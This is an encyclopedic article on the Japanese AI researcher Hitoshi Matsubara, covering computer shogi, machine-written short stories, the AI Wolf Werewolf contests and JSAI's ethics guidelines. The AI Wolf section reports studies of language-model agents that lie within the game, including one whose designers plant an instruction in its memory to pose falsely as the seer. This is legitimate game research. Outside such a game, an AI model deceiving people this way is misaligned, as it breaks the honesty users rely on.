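# Hitoshi Matsubara on the singularity, game AI and the ethics guidelines of Japan's AI society

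## Matsubara's career and the computer shogi project

Hitoshi Matsubara (松原仁, born 1959) is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher known for his work on computer shogi (Japanese chess) and for a project to make AI write short fiction. He headed the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) in the mid-2010s. The member of parliament Jin Matsubara, who writes his name with the same characters, is a different person. Computer shogi is the best introduction to Hitoshi Matsubara's thinking. He followed the field from the years when programs were very weak until they surpassed professional players, and he predicted when the next developments would come.

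### Career

Matsubara was four when the animated series *Astro Boy* began. In 2016 he told the Japan Economic Foundation's magazine that his friends had liked the robot, but he had liked the scientist who built it. In a 2017 lecture, *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるのか* ("How will AI change the world?"), he still named building Astro Boy as his personal aim (Matsubara, 2017). His books include *鉄腕アトムは実現できるか* ("Can Astro Boy be made real?").

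Matsubara took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 1986 and joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a government institute, the same year. In 2000 he became a professor at Future University Hakodate, in northern Japan. He returned to Tokyo in 2020 and stayed until March 2024, according to the University of Tokyo's *令和5年度退職教員の紹介*, a notice of retiring staff. By April 2025 he was a professor at Kyoto Tachibana University, according to a company profile from Mirai Share (2025).

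Matsubara jointly chairs his transport business, Mirai Share, with the computer scientist Hideyuki Nakashima. The company was founded in Hakodate in 2016. Its software recalculates routes as ride requests arrive, so that strangers can share a taxi or minibus with no fixed stops. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (環境省) lists trials in the port of Sakaiminato in 2017 and in Yokohama in 2018.

Matsubara also helped found RoboCup, the robot soccer competition that began in the 1990s. Its organisers set a goal of fielding a humanoid team that could beat the human world champions by 2050.

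### Games as a forbidden subject

Matsubara (2023) recalls in *人生はゲームだ（前編）* ("Life is a game, part one") that his first program was a shogi program, which he wrote in Fortran in the late 1970s and which never ran properly. At graduate school, the atmosphere ruled out games as a research topic, so he worked on image recognition and robots, and continued with shogi out of sight until he was past thirty. When he tried to buy shogi books from his research budget, the office telephoned to question him and made him write a justification. International computing conferences usually held a tournament of chess programs, but when one came to Japan, the local hosts refused to hold the tournament because they feared for the field's reputation.

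From this he argues that the prejudice left Japan behind in AI generally. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon had taken chess as a test problem around 1950, but the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) didn't set up a group for game informatics, which studies both strong programs and the way people play, until 1999. The anecdotes are first-hand, and work on shogi programs did start about 25 years after work on chess, but his conclusion about AI as a whole is less well supported. In the 2016 interview, Matsubara said Japan was about thirty years behind the United States and offered another cause, that the Japanese are weak on the philosophical side of AI.

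Matsubara also admits in the column that he has written hardly any papers on shogi. Soon after making his shogi work public, he turned to promoting the field, and other people developed the strong programs.

### How a shogi program chooses a move

Unlike in chess, a shogi player keeps captured pieces and may later drop one on an empty square in place of a normal move, so the number of choices grows as the game goes on. A player has about 80 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 115 moves. That gives 80^115, or roughly 10^219, possible games, close to the usual estimate of 10^220. The estimate for chess is 10^120. Matsubara (2015), in *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか*, an earlier lecture with nearly the same title, adds that shogi positions are harder to score because so much depends on the many minor pieces.

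No program can search such a game to the end. A program looks a limited number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Alpha-beta pruning shortens the search without changing the result. Suppose the program has established that move A leaves it at least 50 points ahead whatever the reply. If the first reply it examines to move B leaves it 200 points behind, it can abandon B at once, because the opponent's remaining replies could only lower B's value further.

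Kunihito Hoki, a chemist who wrote the program Bonanza, explains in *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* ("Optimal control of game-tree search") how much pruning reduces the search. A full search n moves deep visits 80^n positions, but ideal pruning replaces the 80 with its square root, about 8.9. For a search four moves deep, that cuts the number of positions from 41 million to 6,400. In practice, further shortcuts reduced the growth per move to a factor of about 3 in the opening and 5 in the endgame.

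The scores come from an evaluation function, a formula that rates a position for one side. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature of the position and each w is its weight. In Bonanza, the weights came out at 106 points for a pawn, 428 for a silver general and 700 for a rook. A rook hemmed in along its file lowered its owner's score by up to 61 points, and one with a free run raised it by up to 17. In a simplified sum, a player who has won a silver for two pawns, and whose rook runs free while the opponent's is stuck, leads by 428 − 212 + 17 + 61 = 294 points, or nearly three pawns.

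Programmers used to set such weights by hand and feel. Hoki, borrowing from his work on controlling chemical reactions, had the computer fit about 10,000 of them to 60,000 game records, half of them professional games. For each recorded position the method compares the move actually played with every legal alternative and adds up

J = Σ T(score of alternative − score of move played),

where a short search supplies the scores and T is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A term is close to 1 when the program rates the alternative above the expert's move, and close to 0 when it does not. J is therefore roughly a count of disagreements with strong players, and training nudges the weights to bring it down. Hoki held the total value of the pieces fixed, which rules out the empty solution of setting every weight to zero, and penalised large weights to guard against overfitting. By 2015 Matsubara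 was putting the size of these functions at tens to hundreds of millions of elements.

### How professionals choose one

Human players work quite differently, and Matsubara did his own research on them. *エキスパートの情報処理モデルの構築* ("Building an information-processing model of experts") describes a project on expert intuition in which he used eye-tracking cameras, interviews and recordings of players thinking aloud to study how professionals pick a few candidate moves out of a mass of possible ones. He had also meant to build a computer model of the process, but narrowed the project to the experiments, partly because they took longer than expected.

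Ito, Matsubara and Grimbergen (2002), in *将棋の認知科学的研究（1）* ("A cognitive science approach to shogi"), repeated a classic set of chess memory tests with shogi positions. The results were almost the same as in chess. Stronger players remembered more because they stored wider arrangements of pieces as single units, or chunks. *先を読む頭脳* ("The mind that reads ahead", 2006), which Matsubara wrote with Takeshi Ito and the champion Yoshiharu Habu, is part of this research on how experts understand a position so quickly.

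Hoki later ran Bonanza on a position from these studies. The professionals had concentrated on three moves. Bonanza searched about 100 million positions and devoted 43 per cent of that search to a rook move that was not among the three, but it chose one of the professionals' candidates. Although this is only one position, it shows that a good move reveals little about how it was chosen.

### Akara 2010

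The plan to beat a professional at shogi took shape over drinks in 2007, and Matsubara admits in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professionals against computer shogi") that alcohol helped. He sat on the board of IPSJ, whose fiftieth anniversary fell in 2010, and Nakashima, then president of Matsubara's university, was the society's vice-president. The board adopted the idea in early 2008, with Nakashima as chairman of the project and Matsubara as his deputy. They planned to play a women's professional in early 2009, a male professional that autumn and a top player, ideally Habu, in 2010. Then a likely sponsor withdrew and the financial crisis hit, and by 2010 they had not yet played the first match.

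On 2 April 2010, officers of the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) put on academic gowns and delivered a written challenge to the Japan Shogi Association. Matsubara and Shiratori (2010) describe the scene in *情報処理学会が日本将棋連盟に「コンピュータ将棋」で挑戦状* ("IPSJ challenges the Japan Shogi Association"). The association put forward Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading title holder among the women's professionals, who form a separate category from the main professional ranks.

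Her opponent, Akara 2010, consisted of four existing programs that voted. Gekisashi, the latest computer champion, had three points; GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS had two each. After about two minutes each program named a move. If all four agreed, Akara played it. If not, they searched on and voted again, for up to about eight minutes, after which the move with the most points won. With A to D standing for different moves, some possible final votes look like this:

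| Gekisashi (3) | GPS Shogi (2) | Bonanza (2) | YSS (2) | Points | Akara plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | B | A 5, B 4 | A |
| A | B | B | B | B 6, A 3 | B |
| A | B | B | C | B 4, A 3, C 2 | B |
| A | B | C | D | A 3, others 2 each | A |

Gekisashi's extra point breaks ties, but any two of the others can outvote it when it votes alone. Several developers doubted that a committee would play better than its members until trials during the project showed that it did.

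The game took place at the University of Tokyo on 11 October 2010. Each side had three hours, then a minute per move. Members of Akara's team had studied Shimizu's games and chosen an opening likely to lead to sharp fighting, which suited the programs. In the middle game, the programs' vote produced a sound move that looked like a mistake. Shimizu thought about it for a long time, ran down her clock, erred in the endgame and lost in 86 moves. Professionals judged the position even or in her favour until late in the game.

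Many people complained that more than a hundred computers had ganged up on one woman. Matsubara replied that it took that many to match a human of her ability. The extra hardware may have mattered less than either side supposed. Kaneko and Tanaka, who developed GPS Shogi, note in *多数の計算機を活用したゲーム木探索技術の進歩* ("Advances in game-tree search using many computers", 2013) that the clusters' contribution to Akara's strength was unclear and that they carried a low weight in the vote for that reason. Matsubara had not expected the other complaint, that four programs against one person was unfair, because AI researchers consider a system made of several programs ordinary. He concluded that the public had counted each program as a person.

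### The Denou-sen matches

The next advances came in the Denou-sen, a series of public matches between professionals and programs. The society's project was not directly involved in the series, according to Matsubara (2015) in *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* ("Declaration of the end of the computer shogi project"). In spring 2013, five programs played five professionals, winning three games, losing one and drawing one. The wins were the programs' first over active male professionals.

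In the last game, GPS Shogi ran on 679 machines, most of them iMacs from a student computer room, and beat Hiroyuki Miura, one of the ten or so players in the top league. One master computer kept a tree of likely continuations and distributed its branches to the other machines. Together they examined about 250 million positions a second, which Kaneko and Tanaka say is equivalent to searching about four moves deeper than a single machine.

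Two years later, in 2015, the professionals won 3 to 2, and Matsubara disputed what the score meant. The rules allowed each program only one ordinary computer. The software was also frozen months beforehand and lent to the professional to practise against. Matsubara called this in effect a handicap match in the humans' favour.

The games support him fairly well, since software faults decided two of the three human wins. The program Selene forfeited its game by breaking the rules. Against another program, AWAKE, the professional Akutsu deliberately played into a position that triggered a bug an amateur had already exposed at a public event. The rules barred AWAKE's author from fixing it, and he resigned the game early, partly in protest. Matsubara considered this a bug hunt, closer to software engineering than to shogi, though he granted that Akutsu had stayed within the rules.

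His objection must also concern the freeze on the software, because in 2010 his own side had lent Shimizu the four programs to practise with. He presented that as fair play, since IBM had told Garry Kasparov nothing about Deep Blue before their 1997 chess match. Under the freeze, a program's weaknesses can't be fixed before the game, whereas a professional can still correct his own. This handicap does not fully explain the result, since programs had won four games out of five in 2014 under much the same restrictions.

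### Declaring victory

On 11 October 2015, five years to the day after Akara's win, IPSJ announced that its project was over. Matsubara, by then chairman of the project committee, wrote that computer shogi had caught up with the top professionals. By this he meant that a program would probably come out ahead over many games, not that it would win every time. He conceded that the match against a top professional had not taken place since the project began, but said that the goal had in effect been met.

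His claim is open to question because the project was meant to beat a top professional but never played one. The evidence was also thin. The declaration reports an analysis showing that programs had caught up as of February 2015, but it cites an article by Yoshiyuki Kotani published in August 2014, so the date must have been a projection.

A statistical standard measures strength better than one famous match does. Matsubara had good reason to think so, because he believed that Kasparov was probably still the stronger player when he lost to Deep Blue, and that he lost because of pressure. The society also could not force a champion to play.

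A match in April and May 2017 soon supported Matsubara's claim. Amahiko Sato, the reigning Meijin and so the holder of one of shogi's two most prestigious titles, officially played a program and lost. He had five hours a game. The professional Kazuki Kimura says in *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on AI") that the organisers chose this limit with human stamina in mind and that it let a human play at full strength. A purist could still object that Sato had held one title for a year, while the declaration defines a top professional as someone who has held several major titles for years. But Matsubara was right about the programs' strength, and he announced it before anyone had shown it over the board.

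### His forecasts, and AlphaGo

Matsubara's public estimates should be read as slightly optimistic, because he was also promoting the project. Before the Shimizu game he told reporters that Akara had a 95 per cent chance of winning, but privately he thought it was about 75. His forecasts have still held up well. Soon after that game, he wrote that he expected programs to reach the level of the top professionals by 2015 at the latest. The Meijin did not lose to a program until 2017, but programs may well have reached that level before the match was held.

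In May 2015 he said that a program at full strength could already beat Habu in most games, and that within five or six years no human would be able to win. Nobody tested the first claim, and the second now looks, if anything, cautious. He also warned that shogi's leaders might miss the right moment for a match, as had happened in Othello, where the champion didn't play a computer until 1997 and lost badly. A Meijin did eventually play, but the match with Habu that IPSJ had hoped for never happened.

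His predictions about Go were less accurate. In the same May 2015 lecture he rated Go programs at strong amateur level and called Go the last big board game left. Ten months later AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. In his 2017 slides, Matsubara recalled thinking beforehand that the version described in DeepMind's paper could not beat Lee, but that it just might if its training had gone extremely well since then. After the match he called the result a complete victory, with no serious mistakes by Lee, and suggested that perhaps only China's Ke Jie could still beat the program. Ke Jie lost all three of his games against it in May 2017, as *人工知能が東大に合格する日は来るか* ("Will AI ever get into the University of Tokyo?") recounts.

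AlphaGo's hardware struck Matsubara most. He said in 2016 that anyone could read the algorithms in the papers, but probably only Google had the machines to run them at that level. He wanted Japan's national institutes to share a pool of processors for deep learning. Computer shogi had not shown a similar need for hardware. Hoki had come to the field as an outsider and released his program, Bonanza, for free.

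In the 2015 declaration, Matsubara also described goals beyond the contest. He wanted programs that could give a player of any strength a close game, teach, or learn from each other's games instead of human ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero achieved the last goal in 2017, mastering shogi from only the rules and self-play. Matsubara was also pleased that professionals had begun to check their analysis with computers and adopt moves invented by programs. He thought professionals and computers should cooperate in this way.

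That part has come true almost completely, but with a drawback he did not mention. Habu (2026) writes in *ＡＩと未知* ("AI and the unknown") that nearly all professionals now use AI, and that even experienced ones tend to go wrong when an opponent leaves the lines they have prepared with it. Habu compares the feeling to being set down by helicopter at a thousand metres and told to climb from there.

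## Machines that write stories, and whether a machine can have a mind

Matsubara also used shogi to argue that computers can be creative. In the May 2015 lecture, he disputed the common claims that only people can create and that a program which learns from human games can never go beyond them. He cited two moves that had not occurred to human players. GPS Shogi found one in its 2013 win against Miura. Another program, Ponanza, found the other, and the reigning Meijin copied it in a title match that same year. Matsubara concluded that computers should therefore be able to write fiction too. He headed that slide "a little advertising" because he was already running a project to make them do it.

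The claim about shogi holds up because a program takes the weights in its evaluation function from human games but applies them to positions that no human has looked at, so it can easily prefer a move that nobody has played. The Meijin's example is the stronger of the two because a champion with a title at stake judged Ponanza's move worth playing, whereas GPS Shogi's win doesn't prove that the new move decided the game. Matsubara had much more evidence by the time of a 2018 talk. Programs had played over a million games against one another, compared with about 100,000 recorded professional games, and their discoveries had changed the openings that professionals chose.

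Writing fiction is a much bigger step for a computer than finding new moves. Matsubara (2017), in *Making Artificial Intelligence with Feeling*, described creativity as generating many options at random and choosing the best. A shogi program can choose for itself because its evaluation function scores each option and the result of the game shows whether the scores were any good. In *Can AI Enjoy Novels?* (2016), a conversation with the novelist and comedian Naoki Matayoshi and Keiichi Yoshizaki of the advertising company Dentsu, Matsubara acknowledged that "a good novel" is hard to define because nothing in literature corresponds to winning. The new moves are therefore good evidence that a computer can be original where it can check its own work, but weak evidence that it can write original novels.

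### The Whimsical AI project

The project began in September 2012, before either of the new moves, so they can't have inspired it. Matsubara gives a different origin for it in *What "Creation" Means in an Era Where AI Writes Novels* (2016), the first half of the conversation with Matayoshi and Yoshizaki. Marina Hoshi, daughter of the late science fiction writer Shinichi Hoshi, told him that her father would have used a computer to write stories if he were still alive, and suggested trying it with AI. Her father wrote more than 1,000 "short-shorts", very short stories that usually end in a twist. The project's name, "The Whimsical AI Project: I'm a Writer", plays on two of his titles.

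In *An attempt of automatic generation of short short stories*, Matsubara, Nakashima and colleagues (2013) presented automatic story generation as the next grand challenge after beating a shogi champion. They chose Hoshi for practical reasons. His stories have a clear structure, he had written a good deal about how he made them, and his heirs supplied the texts as electronic files. Scholars had already studied his plots, and his many fans could say what was typical of his work.

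Length also mattered. Computers had already composed haiku, whose fixed syllable pattern rules out most combinations of words. Matsubara, Sato and colleagues (2013) point out in *An attempt at automatic composition of Shin'ichi Hoshi-like short short stories* that prose has few such limits, so far more texts are possible. They thought a full novel was impossible for the computers of the time. But a short-short depends mostly on one new idea, and they hoped a computer could find one by random search.

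Hoshi's pupil Yu Esaka had described a method for finding story ideas. The writer lists pairs of words from old stories, such as "calling" and "echo", in two columns, then shifts one column against the other to make new pairs. When a pair looks new and interesting, the writer builds a story on it. A computer can easily shift the columns, but Matsubara's team considered the method as a whole too abstract to program. It also depends on someone noticing which pairs are interesting, which is the same difficulty as before.

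The team's eventual goal was to enter a computer's story for a literary prize under a pen name and see whether it won. They also imagined cheap fiction made to order, including stories that would appeal to only one reader.

By 2017 Matsubara was saying that a writing machine must be able to produce natural sentences, invent a story and judge whether the result is interesting. His team had managed the first of these.

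### Making "The Day a Computer Writes a Novel"

Satoshi Sato of Nagoya University was in charge of generating text, and his group made both of the project's entries for the Hoshi Shinichi Award, a prize for short fiction that accepts entries from non-humans. Sato (2016) explains in *A Challenge to the Third Hoshi Shinichi Award* that people first wrote a sample story. They divided it into sections, paragraphs and sentences, and wrote rules for putting it back together. Then they wrote alternatives for the rules and for the fragments of text, and added settings to keep the alternatives consistent. Doing all this by hand took about a month per story.

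Their program, GhostWriter, assembles a story from this material. It starts from a set of rules called a story grammar. A simplified rule for the opening looks like this:

Beginning → description of the day + description of the room + description of the character

Each part on the right either splits into smaller parts or ends in a fragment of text. Where several rules fit, the program picks one at random. If a fragment needs a detail that nobody has specified, a module called the configurator fills it in. For example, it chooses the weather from fine, hot, cloudy, rainy and windy. Later details have to agree with earlier ones, so if the day is hot and the owner is at home, the air conditioner may be running. A last module adds the Japanese particles and verb endings and joins the fragments.

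"The Day a Computer Writes a Novel" consists of three episodes and a short closing. The grammar gives every episode the same plot, in which an AI program is unhappy with its situation, something prompts it to write a novel, and it becomes absorbed in writing. An episode is about 33 sentences long. With 99 rules and 20 settings, the grammar can produce more than 1,000 different episodes and more than a million different stories.

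For the first episode, the team chose the main settings as well. The input, printed in Sato's *Can Computer Write a Novel?* (2016), specifies an ordinary male AI with nothing to do, an owner called Yoko who is at home, fashion as the subject of its advice, and a novel labelled "F". In the episode, Yoko slouches on the couch on a gloomy day, playing a silly game. She used to ask her AI what to wear, but tired of it within three months. The AI fears it will soon shut itself down out of boredom, so it opens a new file and writes 0, then 0, 1, 1, and can't stop. Its novel is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The input doesn't mention the weather, so the program supplied the overcast sky.

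Matsubara told Matayoshi that the work was about 80 per cent human and 20 per cent AI. This was his impression, and 20 per cent was probably too high. People invented the plot, wrote the fragments and, as Matsubara said in 2017, chose which of the program's stories to submit. However, Sato's team submitted the text exactly as the program produced it.

There is also some confusion about how the project used Hoshi's stories. According to The Hoshi Library's *The Whimsical A.I. Project*, a page on the writer's official site, the team uses them as data. Other members did analyse them, but Sato describes GhostWriter as working from the sample story and the alternatives his group had written, not learning from Hoshi's stories.

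### The 2016 award

Entries for the third Hoshi award closed in September 2015, and the results came out in March 2016. The award drew 2,561 entries across three divisions, 1,449 of them in the adult division. The judges did not know who or what had written each story. The organisers said that computer programs had helped with eleven of the entries. The makers of four of these published them. Two came from Matsubara's project and two from AI Wolf, a project on programs that play the party game Werewolf. One of the four passed the first round, and the Hoshi Library credits it to Matsubara's project.

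The story got no further in the award's four rounds of judging. Sixteen adult stories passed the third round, and six won awards. Digital Trends' *A Japanese A.I. program just wrote a short novel* wrongly says in its headline that the story "almost won a literary prize". Matsubara said in 2018 that it had lost, as one would expect. The project entered again for the fifth award and did not reach the final round.

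Even the first-round success is hard to assess, because the number of stories that passed is not available. Sato gives a better reason for caution. A prize is awarded for one story, and a bad generator could produce a good story by luck, so even winning would not prove that a program writes as well as people do. The same problem applies to the blind test that Matsubara had set as his goal. A stronger test would use many stories from the same program, without selecting the best.

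Sato thought he had achieved his own, more modest aim, which was that readers should not notice a computer's involvement in the text. He based this on comments from novelists and the audience at a public meeting on 21 March 2016. They already knew how his team had made the stories, so the blind first round is better evidence than their comments. The novelists gave the work about 60 points overall. One told Sato that a story of just over 2,000 characters had little chance when the limit was 10,000. The science fiction writer Satoshi Hase said he was surprised to see proper stories in good prose, but wanted more developed characters and fuller scenes, according to Dentsu-ho's *AI Novel Creation Project Reports on Submission* (2016).

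Language models have since made the hand-built grammar unnecessary. Sato had regretted that GhostWriter couldn't give each character a distinct way of speaking. *AIWolfDial 2025* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which programs received a short profile of an invented person and wrote dialogue to match, and judges ranked how well they did this. Novelists use such models too. The Taipei Times reported that Rie Kudan, who won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known literary award, in January 2024, said about 5 per cent of her book was ChatGPT's sentences word for word. Her use of ChatGPT is closer to the assistance that Matsubara and Matayoshi discussed in 2016 than to a machine winning a prize by itself.

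### AI Wolf

The AI Wolf team had divided the work the other way round. Their programs played a game of Werewolf, and a researcher used the game record as the plot of a story. For the fourth Hoshi award, Matsuyama, Sato and Matsuzaki (2017) built a system that combined the two methods and turned game records into prose automatically.

Matsubara was an early member of AI Wolf, which Fujio Toriumi of the University of Tokyo led. Toriumi, Matsubara and four colleagues presented the project in July 2014, with Matsubara as the last-named author, and he also co-wrote a 2017 paper on its contest. He did not co-write the 2014 paper in which Shinoda, Toriumi and colleagues proposed Werewolf as a standard problem for general AI. Nor did he co-write *Development of AI Wolf Server* (Toriumi, Kajiwara and colleagues, 2014), which described the system on which programs and people play each other. Werewolf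 interested the researchers because the important facts are secret and players have to talk, unlike in shogi, where both players can see the whole board.

In the five-player game, one player is the werewolf, one is a seer and two are ordinary villagers. The fifth, called the possessed, is a human on the werewolf's side. Players know only their own roles. Each day they talk and then vote to execute someone. Each night the werewolf kills a player, and the seer chooses a player and learns whether that player is a werewolf. The villagers win if they execute the werewolf.

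A werewolf who told the truth would lose at once. The possessed often helps the werewolf by pretending to be the seer, so the villagers have to work out which of two claimed seers is lying. If they guess wrong and execute an ordinary villager, and the werewolf then kills the real seer, three players remain, and the werewolf and the possessed have two of the three votes. Even an honest seer can lose this way if the others don't believe the truth.

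AI Wolf has held contests since 2014. In one division the programs use a simplified language made for the game, and in the other they use English or Japanese. Teams run their programs on their own machines and connect to a central server. In the 2025 natural-language contest, each program could speak up to four times per game day. Most programs used a language model, with extra modules to summarise the conversation, guess the other players' roles or plan a strategy. Kano and colleagues ran the games and had four people rank the players in ten recorded games.

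| Program | What it used | Five-player games won | Average rank for natural speech (1 best, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanisLupus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1% | 3.00 |
| kanolab-nw | GPT-4o | 62.7% | 3.12 |
| sunamelli | GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 2.16 |
| CamelliaDragons | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 3.12 |
| GPTaku | Hand-written strategies, ChatGPT for wording | 46.8% | 2.53 |
| yharada | GPT-4o | 46.0% | 2.12 |
| mille | Hand-written rules, no language model | 44.2% | 4.14 |
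| Character-Lab | GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 3.66 |

Talking well and winning were rather different skills. The program yharada sounded the most natural but lost more than half its games. Mille, which reused a system from 2017 and often misunderstood what others said, sounded the worst but still won more often than Character-Lab. Each program played fewer than 80 of these games, and the mix of opponents varied, so small differences in the table mean little.

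A new 13-player version went worse. Programs left questions unanswered, repeated themselves and agreed with one another in succession. One mistake was to complain, before the day's first turn, that everyone was quiet. The three werewolves could confer in secret at night but showed little teamwork. Kano and colleagues still consider it an open question how far language models can lie, because a liar has to keep two versions of the same person in mind.

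Those contests pit programs against each other, but Shibata, Miki and Nakamura (2023), in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding*, tested their program against people. They trained a language model on games played by 15 people to estimate the chance of winning after each possible action. The program did about as well as an average person when it played a villager or the possessed, and worse as the werewolf or the seer.

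Newer work also deals with silence, which can look suspicious in this game. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, built a program for the 2026 contest that drafts several possible contributions and scores each from 1 to 5. It speaks if the best one reaches 4.0, or 4.3 if another player is due to answer. When it plays the possessed, the plan to pose as the seer comes from its designers, who put the instruction in its memory with a weight of a million so that the program would almost always retrieve it. The program can therefore lie effectively without any reason of its own to lie.

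### Can a machine have a mind?

Matsubara wrote a book titled *AIに心は宿るのか* ("Can a mind dwell in AI?"). Around the same time, in 2018, he called AI research a kind of experimental philosophy, in which people build robots to find out what a human being is. He argued that nobody can say exactly what counts as intelligence, and that whether AI can have a mind depends on what the human mind and consciousness are.

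In the 2017 interview, Matsubara said that he and his team were convinced that a computer can do anything a human can. But he thought that existing programs lacked an understanding of meaning and a motive. A program that writes a story doesn't do so because it wants to. He also distinguished between reading feelings and having them. He regarded it as a practical goal to build a companionable robot that might turn on the air conditioner or offer a beer when someone remarks on the heat. But he really wanted a robot that could be worried or puzzled of its own accord, like Astro Boy, who notices that humans find different things beautiful. He said this was still far away.

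Matsubara did not think good results were enough to show that a program understood anything. In July 2018, five people competed against an AI at writing haiku at Hokkaido University. Each poem had to begin with the last two characters of the one before, and the writers had three minutes. Professional haiku poets marked the poems out of ten. The human team won, but the AI wrote the poem with the highest score. Matsubara reported this and added that the AI did not know what its poem meant.

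Matsubara had a looser standard for enjoyment. When he and Matayoshi discussed whether AI can enjoy a story, he said that AI did not yet understand what made its own work interesting. People had programmed even the twist at the end. Ideally, the AI would choose the plot it found most fun, and outside readers would agree. As a step towards this, his team was working on a formula for "Hoshi-ness", so that a program could score its own stories and keep the most Hoshi-like.

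An obvious objection is that such a program would be measuring resemblance, and might predict readers' tastes perfectly while enjoying nothing. In his interviews, Matsubara comes closest to answering this with his hypothesis that human feelings and creativity also come from generating options at random and choosing among them. If that were true, a machine that did both would be missing less than it seems. But his own work gives reasons to doubt the hypothesis. According to his 2013 papers, people are bad at random search, and his studies of shogi professionals found that they consider only a few moves from the start.

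Matayoshi's account of writing doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. He agreed that people struggle to bring in unrelated ideas because they tend to give everything a meaning. He said writers go for walks because they hear things, feel the season and get tired, and their reactions give them ideas. Since childhood he had wanted to say whatever he thought of in front of people and see how they took it. Matsubara said that AI had no consistent self behind its writing, which was why long texts drifted until they no longer seemed to be by one author. Matayoshi rather liked the drift, and imagined a love letter that starts sweetly and ends by insulting its recipient.

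Toru Nishigaki, a professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo, writes in *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* that whether a machine can have a mind depends on which aspect of *kokoro*, the Japanese word for mind or heart, one means. He puts moral responsibility first. If an AI makes a wrong diagnosis, someone has to answer for it, and he thinks this requires a closer look at autonomy. A program could write well, and even enjoy a story, without being able to bear such responsibility. Matsubara did not include responsibility among the things machines lack. In his 2018 talk, he brought up ethics as something to teach the people who use AI.

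## JSAI's Ethical Guidelines and Matsubara's part in them

JSAI took up the question of responsibility while Matsubara was one of its leaders. A committee under Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, wrote the society's Ethical Guidelines. It produced the first draft during Matsubara's presidency, but there is no evidence that he wrote any of it. The board approved the guidelines in early 2017, about eight months after he stepped down.

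### The 2014 cover

In January 2014 JSAI renamed its journal *Artificial Intelligence* and gave it a new cover, hoping to reach readers outside the field. Membership had shrunk by an average of 2 per cent a year for two decades and had only just begun to grow again, according to JSAI's *2014 年定時社員総会(第 29 回)* (2014), the papers for that year's general meeting.

The editorial board had held a competition for the cover. The winning picture showed a cleaning robot as a young woman, with a broom in one hand and a book in the other. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a critical history of the country's AI principles, reports that critics said the picture equated women with housework and that a society run overwhelmingly by men had failed to notice. By 10 January the story had reached the foreign press and JSAI had apologised. In March the journal ran a short feature setting out the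 arguments about the cover.

Matsubara was then one of two vice-presidents and was responsible for awards. Takahira Yamaguchi was president. Matsubara had an article in the January issue, part of a series on what AI is, but nothing links him to the choice of picture. The journal's editor-in-chief was Matsuo, who later chaired the ethics committee.

### From committee to guidelines

The committee came about because Arisa Ema, a JSAI member who studies the place of science and technology in society, pressed for one after the row. Matsuo (2017), in his statement on the finished guidelines, says only that it began in 2014. Matsubara succeeded Yamaguchi as president on 13 June that year, according to JSAI's list of past presidents, so either man may have been in office when the committee began.

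By June 2016 it had nine members, and Matsubara was not one of them. Six of the nine were academics, including Ema and two former JSAI presidents, Toyoaki Nishida and Koichi Hori. The others were a consultant, a science writer and the novelist Satoshi Hase, who had also commented on the Whimsical AI stories.

The members found it hard to agree even on what AI was. In slides from June 2016, Matsuo explained why they wrote a code anyway. AI was in fashion, and he feared that people outside the field would rush out something like "three laws of AI", which would then be used as a political or marketing tool. A code for researchers would give the AI community a voice and the public something definite to criticise.

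The committee published its draft in early June 2016 and discussed it in public at JSAI's annual conference. The draft had ten headings, all about the conduct of people: contribution to humanity, honest conduct, fairness, self-improvement, verification and warning, enlightening society, obeying the law, respect for others, respect for privacy, and accountability.

The nine members gave their reasons that September in a joint article, *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial intelligence and ethics"). Most of the experts on the committee doubted that AI itself posed a risk, because nobody knew how to build a system that could improve its own design. They thought the purposes people set for AI were a more realistic danger, and gave the example of a conversational program that wins someone's affection and then uses it to sell things. They also admitted that experts had misjudged technologies before. They found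 some warnings convincing, such as an analysis by Google researchers of how a system could cause harm because its designers gave it the wrong objective.

The conference audience, the public, ethics specialists and the journal's editors commented on the draft. The committee finished a revised version in December 2016. In it, the committee merged several of the headings, added an article on keeping AI safe and under control, and turned the heading about enlightening society into a duty to communicate with the public and learn from it. The committee also added Article 9, which applies to AI itself. JSAI announced the board's approval on 28 February 2017.

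### What Matsubara did and said

The draft and its public discussion came in the last three weeks of Matsubara's presidency, which ended on 24 June 2016. The revision and approval came under his successor, Seiji Yamada. The Japan Economic Foundation's interview with Matsubara can mislead because it appeared in the July/August 2016 issue and still introduces him as president, although JSAI's July journal opened with a greeting from Yamada.

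As JSAI's president, Matsubara chaired its board, so he had some formal oversight of the committee for up to two years, and the committee probably had at least his consent. Article 9 was not in the published draft when he left office. The evidence therefore supports crediting him with leading the society during the drafting, but not with the text.

Matsubara has said little about the guidelines himself. When the foundation's interviewer asked what JSAI was doing, he talked about its history, its coming thirtieth anniversary and its 4,000 members, but did not mention the committee or the draft. But on the last slide of his lecture of 23 February 2017, five days before the announcement, he noted that JSAI had had an ethics committee since 2014 and had recently published a draft code. Just above this he wrote that it is up to humans whether AI turns out good or bad. That is close to the thinking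 behind the June draft, whose rules applied only to people. He does not seem to have commented publicly on the cover or on Article 9.

### The nine articles

The first eight articles of *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* apply to JSAI's members, whom the preamble treats as highly specialised professionals.

| Article | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Work for peace, safety and the public interest; protect human rights; remove threats to human safety |
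| 2. Laws and regulations | Respect the law, intellectual property and contracts; never use AI with the intention of harming others, even indirectly |
| 3. Privacy | Handle personal information properly and lawfully |
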